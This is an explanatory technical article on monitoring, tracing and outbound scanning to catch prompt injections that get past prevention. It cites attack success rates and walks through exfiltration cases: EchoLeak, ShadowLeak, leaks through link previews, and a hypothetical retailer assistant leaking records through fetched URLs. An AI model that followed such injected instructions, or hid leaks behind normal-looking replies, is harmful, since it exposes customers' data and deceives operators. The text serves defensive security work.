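# Monitoring and tracing to detect prompt injections that get past prevention

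## Why injections get through and what can still be observed

A prompt injection is text that causes a language model to follow instructions its operator or user did not give. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the conversation. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves it where the system will later read it while working for someone else, such as in an email, a web page or a comment in a code file. Agents are language models that work in steps and can call tools such as search, email or a database. Indirect injection is the bigger worry for agents because they read a lot of text written by strangers and can act on it.

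Operators have several ways to stop injections before they take effect, and some have improved a lot during 2026, but some injections still get through. Operators therefore also need a way to detect the attacks that succeed. The main options are to scan outgoing data for personal information and secrets, raise an alert when the rate of suspicious requests changes, and record every step of a request so that an investigator can reconstruct it.

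### Instructions and data in one sequence

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Willison (2025) recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he coined it by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on websites in which text typed into a form reaches the database and runs as a command. Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The website sends its command and the visitor's text to the database separately, and the database engine never interprets the text as a command.

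That cure can't be applied to a language model. The application joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved content into one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. A label such as "what follows is a customer's email" is just more tokens. Training can make a model much less likely to act on text that follows such a label, but the model may still do so, and an attacker can keep searching for wording that the training did not cover.

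In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls language models "inherently confusable". The phrase refers to the "confused deputy", an older security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting for it. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. This is a judgement about how current models work, and the post does not prove it. David C advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and keeping language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. David C also advises operators to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, its tool use and its calls to other software. Failed calls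 may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack.

### How much gets past prevention

Prevention usually has several layers. Developers train the model to rank instructions from the operator and user above anything in the material it reads. Input filters, often small classifiers, block incoming text that resembles an injection. Applications mark untrusted text with delimiters or tags and tell the model to treat it as data. Tool limits restrict what the model can do once it has read untrusted text. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* adds sandboxing, link checks and a request for the user's confirmation before consequential actions.

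Unlike training, filters and marking, limits on tools work even when nothing recognises the attack. David C wants designers to concentrate on such safeguards and repeats the rule that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. This rule makes an assistant less useful. An assistant that followed it could not search all customer records while answering an email from an unknown address, as support staff routinely do.

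Training, filters and marking have done badly against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, using attacks fitted to each one. Two of the 12 mainly address jailbreaks, where users coax a model into producing forbidden content; the rest bear on injection. Defence papers had typically tested against fixed lists of old attacks, or against generic optimisation with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead generated candidate attacks, tried them on the defended system, scored the results, and used the scores to produce better candidates. They built versions of this loop using gradients, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, and also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

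Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences. Two defences, marking untrusted text and repeating the user's request after it, had held success to as little as 1% on a standard set of fixed attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%. The search beat three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's, and treats a repeated tool call as a sign that the retrieved content caused it. It failed against 76% of attacks designed without knowledge of it and 95% of those designed with that knowledge. In an earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues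 bypassed all eight defences they tried, with success rates above 50%.

These figures measure what a determined attacker can find with plenty of computing power and, against filters, with the filter's confidence score as feedback. An attacker emailing a retailer would not see that score. None of the 12 defences limited tools, so the study did not test that layer. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, but they found that many successful injections read like ordinary office procedure, which a filter could not flag out of context without also flagging many more harmless texts. A monitor that runs the same kind of classifier on the same text has the same problem.

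Models have become harder to hijack since then. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 5 model improved on its predecessor's agentic safety most in resistance to injection. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. For browser agents, the rate was 3.7% without extra protection and zero across 129 scenarios with two added layers, one that scans incoming data and one that blocks dangerous actions. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it covers.

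OpenAI's numbers are similar. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% accuracy on several indirect injection tests and failed on 0.05% of the direct injections written by GPT-Red, an attack model that OpenAI trains and keeps in-house. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8% of a "stronger" set of injections still succeed. For the later GPT-6 Sol, Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim of 99.99% robustness to direct injection. The model's 97.13% score on indirect injection means that nearly 3 in 100 attempts get through.

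Automated attackers have also improved. On a selected subset of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues found that their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human contestants collectively succeeded every time. GPT-Red, however, did better than humans, finding working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

Independent benchmarks report higher success rates, mostly on models a generation or more behind. *INFUSE* (2026) found that an average of 19.6% of attack runs succeeded when judged by a language model, and 15.4% when judged by a rule-based check. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested attacks that tamper with the user's task instead of openly replacing it. Against undefended models, these attacks succeeded between 11.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 23.2% (DeepSeek V3.1) of the time. Marking the untrusted text lowered the rate for Sonnet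 4.5 to 8.1% but did not change the rate for Kimi K2.5. More training data doesn't always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A larger collection of attacks may also only repeat the same one many times.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to provoke, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and make no claim about how often attacks occur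 in real-world use.

These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking models, because the same model's results vary between tests. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the contest. In Anthropic's browser tests, they succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards and 1.4% with them. On a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, 4.7% succeeded at the first attempt, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Comparisons can be unfair even within a single test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, trained against Claude models, and that replaying a recorded session on a different model can produce unexpected behaviour.

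Repeated attempts matter more to an operator than the ranking. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% at one attempt to 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. If attempts were independent, the last figure would be about 99%, so some scenarios probably resist nearly every attack while others fail quickly. An attacker who can keep sending emails will find the vulnerable scenarios. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate of direct attacks on GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with a single message to 24.7% over a conversation, although the rate fell for three Amazon models in the study.

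### What can still be observed

Prevention stops an attack before it does harm. Detection establishes that an attack has happened or is under way. Response contains the damage and fixes whatever let the attack in. The same software can serve for prevention or detection, depending on when it runs. For example, an outbound scan automatically checks departing data for personal information, passwords or other protected content. It works as prevention if it holds each message until the check is finished and can block it. If it reads the logs an hour later, it works as detection, because it can alert the operator to a leak but can't stop it. Blocking delays every request, and each false alarm keeps a customer waiting, whereas a later scan leaves time for slower checks and human review.

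Reading the agent's replies is a poor way to detect injections. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the agent marks an email about a critical deadline as read, then gives a normal-looking inbox summary that omits the deadline. Dziemian and colleagues note that many products show a history of the agent's tool use, but that its length makes human inspection impractical.

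Suppose a retailer's support assistant handles 50,000 requests a day. It reads customers' emails, looks up customer records, fetches links and drafts replies. It therefore has all of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An email containing an injection makes the assistant look up another customer's record, put the data into a web address on the attacker's server and fetch that address, which sends the attacker the data. The drafted reply looks normal. Restricting the lookup tool to the sender's own record would have prevented this leak, but the retailer lets the assistant search all records because customers often write from email addresses it does not have on file.

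The attack passes five places where the retailer could observe it:

1. Incoming content. The email holds the attacker's text in full, though nothing has happened yet and the text may resemble an ordinary request.
2. The assembled context. This is everything the application puts before the model, including its standing instructions, the email and, after the lookup, the record. It establishes which text reached the model and where that text came from.
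3. The model's output. The drafted reply gives nothing away. The model also writes out its requests to tools, and those are more revealing.
4. Tool calls. A tool call consists of the request, its arguments and the result. Here one call retrieves the record of somebody other than the sender, and the next contains parts of that record inside a web address.
5. Network egress, meaning the data that leaves by any route. A request goes to a server with which the retailer has no business. Encryption may hide everything except the server's name, unless the retailer's own equipment sits where it can read the full address.

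The injected text is in the email and the assembled context, while the theft shows up in the tool calls and network traffic. Someone who sees only the outgoing traffic knows that data has left but not which email to remove. Linking the traffic to the email requires a record of every step in handling a single request.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Whatever it watches, a detector puts a flag on requests it judges suspicious, and it makes two kinds of error. Suppose that 50 of the retailer's 50,000 daily requests contain an injection, and that a detector produces these invented counts:

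| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless requests | 500 | 49,450 | 49,950 |
| Total | 540 | 49,460 | 50,000 |

The detector flags 40 of the 50 attacks, so its recall is 80%. It also flags 500 of the 49,950 harmless requests, a false-positive rate of about 1%. Only 40 of its 540 flags are attacks, so its precision is about 7%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the recall and false-positive rate even though the retailer's staff would find nothing wrong in 13 of every 14 flags they opened. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of the time, compared with about 99.0% for this one.

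Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. With 5 attacks a day and the same detector, about 4 of 504 flags would be real, which is less than 1%. Recall counts every attack equally, including those the model ignored. If 2% of the 50 injections work, one customer's data leaks each day on average. The chance of catching that attack may be lower than 80%, even with 80% recall, because an attacker skilled enough to get past the model has probably also taken care to look harmless to a classifier.

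## How outbound scanning recognises personal data and secrets

An attacker can reword an injection until no classifier flags it, but the stolen data still has to leave the system. An outbound scan looks for that data, which may be personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, addresses, account numbers and health details, or secrets, such as passwords and API keys (strings that programs use to log in to other services). The scan does not depend on the attacker's wording, so it can catch a leak from an injection that nobody has seen before. Its main weakness is that personal data also leaves the system for legitimate reasons, such as when a support assistant routinely sends it to customers.

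### From departing text to a decision

When the retailer's hijacked assistant fetches a web address containing another customer's record, the scanner first extracts the text from the tool call's arguments, as it would extract the body and attachments of an email. Then it decodes common formats. An @ sign often appears as %40 in a web address, so a pattern for email addresses does not match "maria%40example.com" until the scanner converts it back. An encoding that the scanner cannot decode can hide the data completely.

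Next, the scanner runs its recognisers. Each one looks for one or more types of data and returns the type, position and confidence score of every match. The scanner may raise a score if a related word such as "card" appears nearby, and it discards matches that score below a threshold. It then applies the operator's policy for that data type and channel, which may be to allow the message, allow it and alert someone, redact the match, or block the message.

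*Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) notes that production systems often combine fixed patterns, models that recognise names, and other classifiers. Presidio, a widely used open-source tool originally developed by Microsoft, combines patterns and models. According to Microsoft's documentation, a central engine runs a set of recognisers, and a pattern recogniser consists of a text pattern, context words and validation rules. Microsoft's *Customizing Presidio Analyzer* includes an example of a custom recogniser for plain numbers, which finds "510" in "I live in 510 Broad st." and scores it 0.5. Whoever writes the pattern picks this score, so it is not a measured probability. The default threshold is 0, so Presidio returns even the weakest matches unless the operator sets a higher one.

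Chat assistants complicate this procedure because they usually send a reply to the user word by word, as the model writes it. The first twelve digits of a card number may be on the user's screen before the last ones reach the scanner. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways of handling this in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models. In synchronous mode, Bedrock scans each chunk of the reply before sending it, which delays the text. In asynchronous mode, it sends each chunk at once, scans it afterwards, and cuts off the rest of the reply if it finds sensitive data. Some of that data may already have reached the user, and Bedrock does not offer masking in this mode. Even in synchronous mode, a number can be split across two chunks, so the scanner has to keep the end of one chunk and read it again with the next.

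The retailer's assistant drafts emails, so the scanner can check each complete email before it is sent. Tool calls are also easy to hold for scanning, because the application can wait for the model to finish writing the arguments before executing the call.

### Patterns and checksums

A regular expression is a formula for the shape of a piece of text, such as 16 digits in groups of four. It runs fast and suits data with a fixed format, but many harmless numbers have the same shape. A checksum removes most of them. The last digit of a card number is there to make the whole number pass the Luhn check, which works as follows:

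1. Starting from the second-last digit and moving left, double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit exceeds 9, subtract 9 from it.
3. Add up all the digits, doubled and undoubled. The number passes if the sum is a multiple of 10.

In the test card number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s, which contribute 8 and 14. The eight remaining 1s contribute 8, so the sum is 30 and the number passes.

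One in ten random 16-digit numbers also passes the checksum, because for any first 15 digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits brings the sum to a multiple of 10. If the retailer sends 2,000 replies a day that each quote a random 16-digit parcel number, about 200 of those numbers will look like valid cards, unless the pattern also checks the opening digits, which identify the card network. Presidio adds to the problem by default, because it gives any number that passes its checksum the top score of 1.0, even when no context word supports it.

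The surrounding words can settle many of these cases. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a detector built at Cisco. Its labelling rules exclude the test number above when the text calls it an order number, but include 1234-5678-9012-3456 when the text calls it a credit card number, even though that number fails the Luhn check. Hsu and Berlin leave checksums to a later step so that an operator can still review partly masked or unusual numbers.

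### Named-entity models

Names have no checksum, and postal addresses vary from country to country, so scanners need a named-entity model to recognise them. This is a neural network that uses the surrounding words to label each token as part of a name, an address or some other type, or as none of these. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a recent open example with eight categories, including one for secrets.

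Such models depend heavily on context. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested their own filter on roughly 3,600 short English examples. The filter found 86% of the items when the text named the type first, as in "This is my home landline number" followed by the number, 71% when the type came afterwards, and 58% when the value stood alone. For phone numbers, recall fell from 92% with a clue in front to 32% without one. An attacker can exploit this weakness by injecting an instruction that has the targeted model put a bare value in a web address, with no surrounding text to identify it.

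Named-entity models also flag harmless text. *Adaptive PII Mitigation Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) found that Presidio, which uses such a model alongside its patterns, failed to distinguish "Black Friday" from a sensitive date, though the comparison was with the paper's own detector. Sometimes a model finds the right item but gives it the wrong type. In one of Hsu and Berlin's examples, a competing model labelled a French driving licence number as an IP address. A policy that blocked licence numbers but only logged IP addresses would let that number through.

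### Matching the operator's own records

Because the retailer already holds its customers' records, it can check whether a string matches one of them, while general detectors can only guess whether the string might be somebody's data. The retailer puts each sensitive field into a standard form (lower case, no spaces, phone numbers with the country code), computes its hash and stores the hash in a table. A hash is a short code that is the same for equal inputs but does not directly reveal the input. The scanner standardises and hashes candidate strings in outbound text and looks them up in the table, so it never needs the records themselves.

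Someone who steals a table of plain hashes of phone numbers could still recover the numbers. There are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, so the thief could hash every one and look for matches in the table. A keyed hash, which mixes in a key, prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

This method rarely mistakes a parcel number for a card number, because it matches only exact values on file. Its false alarms come from values that many people share, such as a first name or a postcode, so the operator may require two or three fields of the same record to appear close together. It misses records added since the table was last updated, spellings that the standard form does not cover, and facts that have no field of their own, such as a health problem that a customer mentioned in a complaint. A match also identifies whose record the data came from, which is a great advantage for detecting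 injections.

### Entropy tests for keys

Many services issue keys with a recognisable format. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a study of credentials exposed in live web applications, reports that patterns for specific formats give fewer false positives than a general search for random-looking strings. For keys with no known format, a scanner can fall back on Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a string spreads over its different characters:

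H = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the fraction of the string made up of character c, and the sum runs over each distinct character. The string "aaaaaaaa" has an entropy of 0 bits per character. In "password", six letters appear once and "s" appears twice, so H = 6 × (1/8 × 3) + 1/4 × 2 = 2.75 bits. The random-looking "k7Qz9xP2" has eight distinct characters and reaches 3 bits, the maximum for a string of that length.

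But "abcdefgh" also scores 3 bits, because the formula ignores the order of the characters. At this length, the gap between a dictionary word and a random key is too small to be useful. The test works better on long strings, because a string of 32 characters can reach 5 bits, which leaves more room for a threshold.

Many long, random-looking (high-entropy) strings are harmless. *Secrets That Survive Everything* lists hashed file names and base64-encoded resources (files written out as plain characters) among the sources of false alarms, and recommends looking for a telling name such as "apiKey" next to the string. *Argus* (2025) adds checks for readable strings and common placeholders before a language model judges the context. Entropy is still useful, though. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) trained a classifier to separate real keys from placeholders in chat logs, and entropy was one of its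 two most important features.

Trained models can do much better than patterns and entropy alone. Rahman, Wahab and Sohan (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a language model that reached an F1 score of 0.985 on code from 818 repositories. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. On another set of code files, de Bourcy and colleagues measured 96.5% recall and 74.7% precision for Privacy Filter, counted by token. They report that its typical false alarms include hashes and sample credentials, and that its misses include new key formats. Both results are for source code, so they may not carry over to emails and tool calls.

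### Measured accuracy

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, independently tested Privacy Filter on 32 test sets in 14 languages and compared it with Presidio on several of them. Neither tool was tuned for the test sets, and a match counted only if it began and ended at the right character.

| Test set | Text | Privacy Filter precision | Privacy Filter recall | Privacy Filter F1 | Presidio F1 |
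|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy | Synthetic, general | 86.2% | 84.9% | 0.855 | 0.431 |
| Nemotron-PII | Synthetic, general | 46.4% | 70.4% | 0.559 | 0.438 |
| Kiji, English | Customer support | 46.2% | 84.1% | 0.596 | 0.430 |
| Kiji, Spanish | Customer support | 53.8% | 80.5% | 0.645 | 0.366 |
| Gretel, English | Financial documents | 63.8% | 49.0% | 0.554 | 0.388 |
| SPY, medical | Synthetic consultations | 32.4% | 81.8% | 0.464 | 0.273 |

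Kiji is the closest to the retailer's case. On the English part of Kiji, Privacy Filter found most of the personal data, but more than half of its flags were wrong or had the wrong boundaries. Its F1 was 0.98 for email addresses, 0.92 for phone numbers and 0.86 for account numbers, but only 0.53 for dates, 0.39 for names and 0.30 for postal addresses. Presidio did somewhat worse in German (0.37) and Spanish (0.37) than in English (0.43) and French (0.41).

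Precision on SPY is low partly because of how the test set defines PII. De Bourcy and colleagues point out that SPY labels only details about the person writing, so a correctly recognised detail about anyone else counts as an error. Details about other people are the most important ones for the retailer to find.

Detectors also score lower when they must mark exactly where each item starts and ends. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records covering 25 languages and 51 types of data. Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.17 when boundaries had to be exact and 0.51 when any overlap with an item of the right type counted. An overlap is enough for an alert, but redaction with the wrong boundaries can leave half an address in the text.

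Presidio scored 0.20 on the overlap measure, and the best detector, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.64. Presidio's recall was 7% on the most sensitive types, such as health, religion and date of birth, and 2% on partial items such as the last four digits of a number. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall was 77% and 84% respectively. Vats and colleagues warn that synthetic text may state sensitive facts unusually clearly, which would inflate the language models' scores.

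Coverage also explains part of Presidio's poor results. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) counts 18 types of data that Presidio looks for. In the paper's own test, Presidio had 15% precision and 13% recall, but about a quarter of the labelled items were accounting terms from company filings, which a PII tool isn't meant to flag. Presidio's F1 for email addresses was only 0.13, but their format is so regular that mismatched labels are a likelier cause than failed recognition. Presidio's errors also depend on the kind of text. On transcripts of maths tutoring, *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) measured 75% recall but only 25% precision, because Presidio flagged ordinary numbers as identifiers.

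Operators usually start from the number of false alarms they can tolerate, so Hsu and Berlin set every detector's threshold so that each category of data caused false flags in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. They then measured recall on the AI4Privacy test set, using their own labels. Their detector found 98% of credit card numbers, 92% of Social Security numbers and 85% of tax numbers, compared with 69%, 49% and 64% for NVIDIA's GLiNER model. When the same output was scored against the test set's original labels, their detector's recall on Social Security numbers dropped from 92% to 24%. The original labels include many strings that appear with no sign of their type, such as the one in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which is labelled as a passport number.

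NVIDIA's model found over 99% of IP addresses in Nemotron-PII under the original labels, which skip IP addresses inside web addresses, but only 72% once Hsu and Berlin counted those too. Because data can leak through web addresses, operators should test a scanner on their own outgoing web addresses as well as on ordinary prose.

Recall varies widely by language. For card, Social Security and tax numbers on which both sets of labels agreed, Hsu and Berlin's detector had near-perfect recall in English and Dutch but only 65% in Hindi and Telugu. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) measured only 36% recall even with the best available named-entity model for each locale, compared with 44% for GPT-4o and 61% for its own combination of methods.

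Uppala found that Privacy Filter's F1 for names in encyclopedia-style text was 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian. De Bourcy and colleagues report 86% recall in Arabic and 89% in Russian, but they used synthetic data and counted all types of personal data, not only names. Encyclopedia text is a harsh test because the filter targets the names of private people. An operator with customers in those languages should still not rely on the developer's figures alone.

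### Personal data that is supposed to leave

Suppose 15,000 of the retailer's replies each day rightly contain customer data, such as the delivery address for an order. A scanner that only checks for PII would flag all of them, even if it recognised PII perfectly. Better recognition would not prevent these alerts, because the data is personal and the customer is entitled to it.

Suppose a scanner checks whether the data belongs to the customer in the ticket, and wrongly flags 0.5% of those replies. It would raise about 75 false alerts a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take one person a little over six hours.

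This recipient-aware scanner needs more than the text of the reply. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) and *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) both start from contextual integrity, a theory that judges a flow of information by five facts: the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, its type, and the terms on which it may be shared. The retailer's scanner must know which customer the ticket belongs to, who will receive the message, whose record each item came from, and which items the request calls for. Matching an item against the hashed records identifies its owner. The ticketing system should supply the customer and the task, because a hijacked model could name any customer as the rightful recipient.

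Identifying the customer is the hard part. When an email comes from an unknown address, the retailer may have to rely on an order number and postcode. Some legitimate replies also contain another person's data, such as a gift recipient's address. Cases like these would make up many of the 75 false alerts. An attacker who can get a ticket attached to the victim's account would pass the check.

Wang and Zhang measured how much the criterion for auditing outgoing actions affects disclosure. They ran agents on five models through 389 tasks using working email, chat and calendar software. A separate model, GPT-5.4, served as the auditor. It listed the information each agent had read, then decided before each outgoing action whether to allow the action, make its content less specific or block it. Without an audit, the agents disclosed protected information in 46.8% of tasks. The rate fell to 26.5%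 when the auditor looked for other people's PII, 19.7% when it checked whether the task needed the information, and 17.8% when it judged whether the information was appropriate for the recipient and purpose. With the last criterion, the agents' average helpfulness fell only from 2.60 to 2.59 on a three-point scale.

These were careless disclosures with no attacker involved, so the figures do not show how well the audit would stop an injection. The auditor also reads the results of the agent's tool calls, where an attacker's text would be, and that text could mislead it. A plain comparison of customer numbers is cruder, but it does not follow instructions in injected text. Asking the agent to check itself is weaker still. *Capable but Careless* (2026) gives the agent a checklist to apply before sending anything, including whether every detail is necessary and suits the recipient, but an injection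 that has taken control of the agent can tell it to ignore the list. Even without an attacker, a general privacy instruction only lowered Wang and Zhang's leak rate to 43.0%.

Some leaks contain no protected item. *PrivacyFlow* describes disclosures in which the agent leaves out the sensitive fact but gives enough context for the recipient to deduce it. For example, a reply may mention a weekly appointment at a cancer clinic without stating a diagnosis, which leaves no diagnosis for a recogniser to find.

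The channel can make it easier to decide whether personal data should raise an alert. Customer data is normal in a reply to that customer but unusual in a web address that the assistant fetches. A simple PII check on the retailer's fetch tool may therefore raise few false alerts, apart from cases such as parcel-tracking links that include a postcode. The fetch tool is also how the customer's record leaves in the example.

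### Blocking, redacting or alerting

Bedrock offers three responses to a match, which AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls Block, Mask and Detect. Block replaces the content with a fixed message, Mask replaces the sensitive item with a tag such as {NAME}, and Detect takes no action but reports the match to the operator. Each has a different cost:

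| Response | Delay | Damage if the flag is wrong | What an attacker can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Message waits for the scan | The reply or task fails | In a chat, that a scanner objected; on a silent channel, very little |
| Redact | Message waits for the scan | The reply arrives with gaps | That the injection worked, and what type of data the scanner found |
| Silent alert | None | Staff time | Nothing about the scanner, but the attacker gets the data |

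Scanning often adds little delay. The four detectors that Hsu and Berlin timed took a median of 20 to 174 milliseconds per input on a workstation graphics card, which is too short to notice in an email. An audit by a large language model takes longer and costs more, so the retailer might reserve it for messages that a cheaper recogniser has already flagged.

Wrong flags are usually the larger problem. If the retailer redacted everything that Privacy Filter flagged, it would remove delivery addresses from replies to the people who live there. Blocking those replies would be worse, since the customers would get no answer. The recipient-aware scanner would reduce the number of affected replies to about 75 a day, and a member of staff could release most of them after a short delay.

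How much a scanner reveals to an attacker depends on the channel. In a chat window, a visible refusal confirms that a scanner is running, and the attacker can try other formats until one passes. When the data was meant to go to the attacker's server and the scanner blocks the request, the attacker receives nothing and cannot tell whether the scanner stopped the request, the model ignored the injection, or nobody has processed the email yet. Redaction reveals more on this channel, because a request that arrives with {NAME} in place of the name shows the attacker that the model followed the injection and that only the scanner prevented the leak.

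It makes sense for the retailer to block a fetch that contains a customer's record, since few legitimate fetches do, and to hold a reply for review when it contains data from someone else's account. Silent alerts suit data that would do little harm if it leaked, and scanners that are still on trial. AWS recommends its Detect option for evaluating a new configuration. The retailer could run a scanner this way for a few weeks and count the false alarms before letting it stop messages.

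## Leaks that content scanning misses, and the checks that cover some of them

Even a scanner that recognised every name, card number and key would miss some attacks, for one of four reasons:

1. The scanner stands at the wrong exit. It may read the retailer's outgoing replies, for example, while the data leaves in a web address that the assistant fetches.
2. The data has changed form, so no pattern or stored value matches it.
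3. The data leaves in pieces, each too small to recognise.
4. No protected data leaves at all. The injection makes the assistant delete a file or write a biased summary.

Operators can catch some of the leaks that content scanning misses by checking where data goes, planting fake secrets, and adding up what a whole conversation has disclosed. These checks don't detect harm that involves no leak.

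### The wrong exit

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured how much an operator would miss by reading only an agent's replies. They ran an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, put sensitive data such as an API key in its context, and asked it to summarise a web page. The application fetched the page and added its text to the context, including an injection that told the agent to send the data to the attacker's server. Lan and colleagues placed the injection in one of four parts of the page, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and had the agent send the data whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

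The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. In 95% of these successful attacks, its final reply looked harmless.

The 88.1% is a poor guide to commercial products because the model was small, its standing instructions covered only the format of tool calls, and the data was in plain view. Lan and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because their injections were simple, but they also say the set-up favoured the attacker, and recent commercial models resist far more often. The 95% is more useful because it concerns what the reply looks like once an attack has worked, and attackers benefit from a normal-looking reply whichever model they target.

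The retailer can close this gap by scanning tool calls as well as replies. Other exits lie in software that the operator does not run. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that searches an employee's email, files and chats, had such an exit until May 2025. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how researchers at the security firm Aim got data out through it:

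1. The attacker emails an employee. The text reads like instructions to the recipient and never mentions an AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. The injection makes Copilot place sensitive data in the address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removes outside links and images, but it failed to recognise an alternative way of writing them.
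4. The employee's browser tries to load the image without a click. The page allows images only from listed domains, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside addresses on request. That service passed the data to the attacker's server.

Only Microsoft could have scanned Copilot's raw answer before the browser displayed it, and such a scan could have found the data in the image address. Microsoft could also have monitored what its Teams service fetched. The employer's network monitor would have recorded a browser contacting Microsoft, which is routine traffic. The sources that Copilot lists under an answer would not have revealed the email, because the injection also told Copilot not to mention it.

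Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and published their findings on 11 June, after the flaw was patched. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral study the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) as a chain of bypassed safeguards. Each safeguard covered part of the route, and the attack had to bypass every one.

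Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack in which the stolen data never passed through the victim's browser or network. The target was Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that spends several minutes searching the web and any accounts the user has connected. The user asked for a report on the day's emails, one of which contained an injection. The agent found an employee's name and address in another email, added them to the attacker's URL and opened it. Because the request came from OpenAI's cloud, the user's employer had no way to observe it, and only OpenAI could see the tool call.

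Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it by early August. Radware mentions no theft from a real user. It claims the attack succeeded 100% of the time in repeated tests, but OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes what appears to be the same email and says it worked 50% of the time. The two companies may have tested different versions, since Radware sent OpenAI a more reliable variant a day after its first report.

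A scanner that inspects only the agent's own fetches would miss a leak in which a messaging app makes the request. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes this attack on agents that answer through services such as Slack and Telegram. An injection makes the agent write a link with private data in the address, and the app sends that data out when it fetches the address to build a preview. OpenClaw, a popular agent, was exposed by default when used through Telegram, although a setting turns the previews off.

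Even a message to the user can leak data. Willison (2026), in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, notes that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user without approval, and that opening the email loaded images from outside servers. An operator who exempted internal email from scanning would have missed this leak.

The retailer's review queue has a similar weakness. If staff check held replies in a program that loads images, opening a suspicious draft could send the data to the attacker. The queue should show drafts as plain text, and the scanner should treat every address in a draft as one that software will fetch.

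### Data that has changed form

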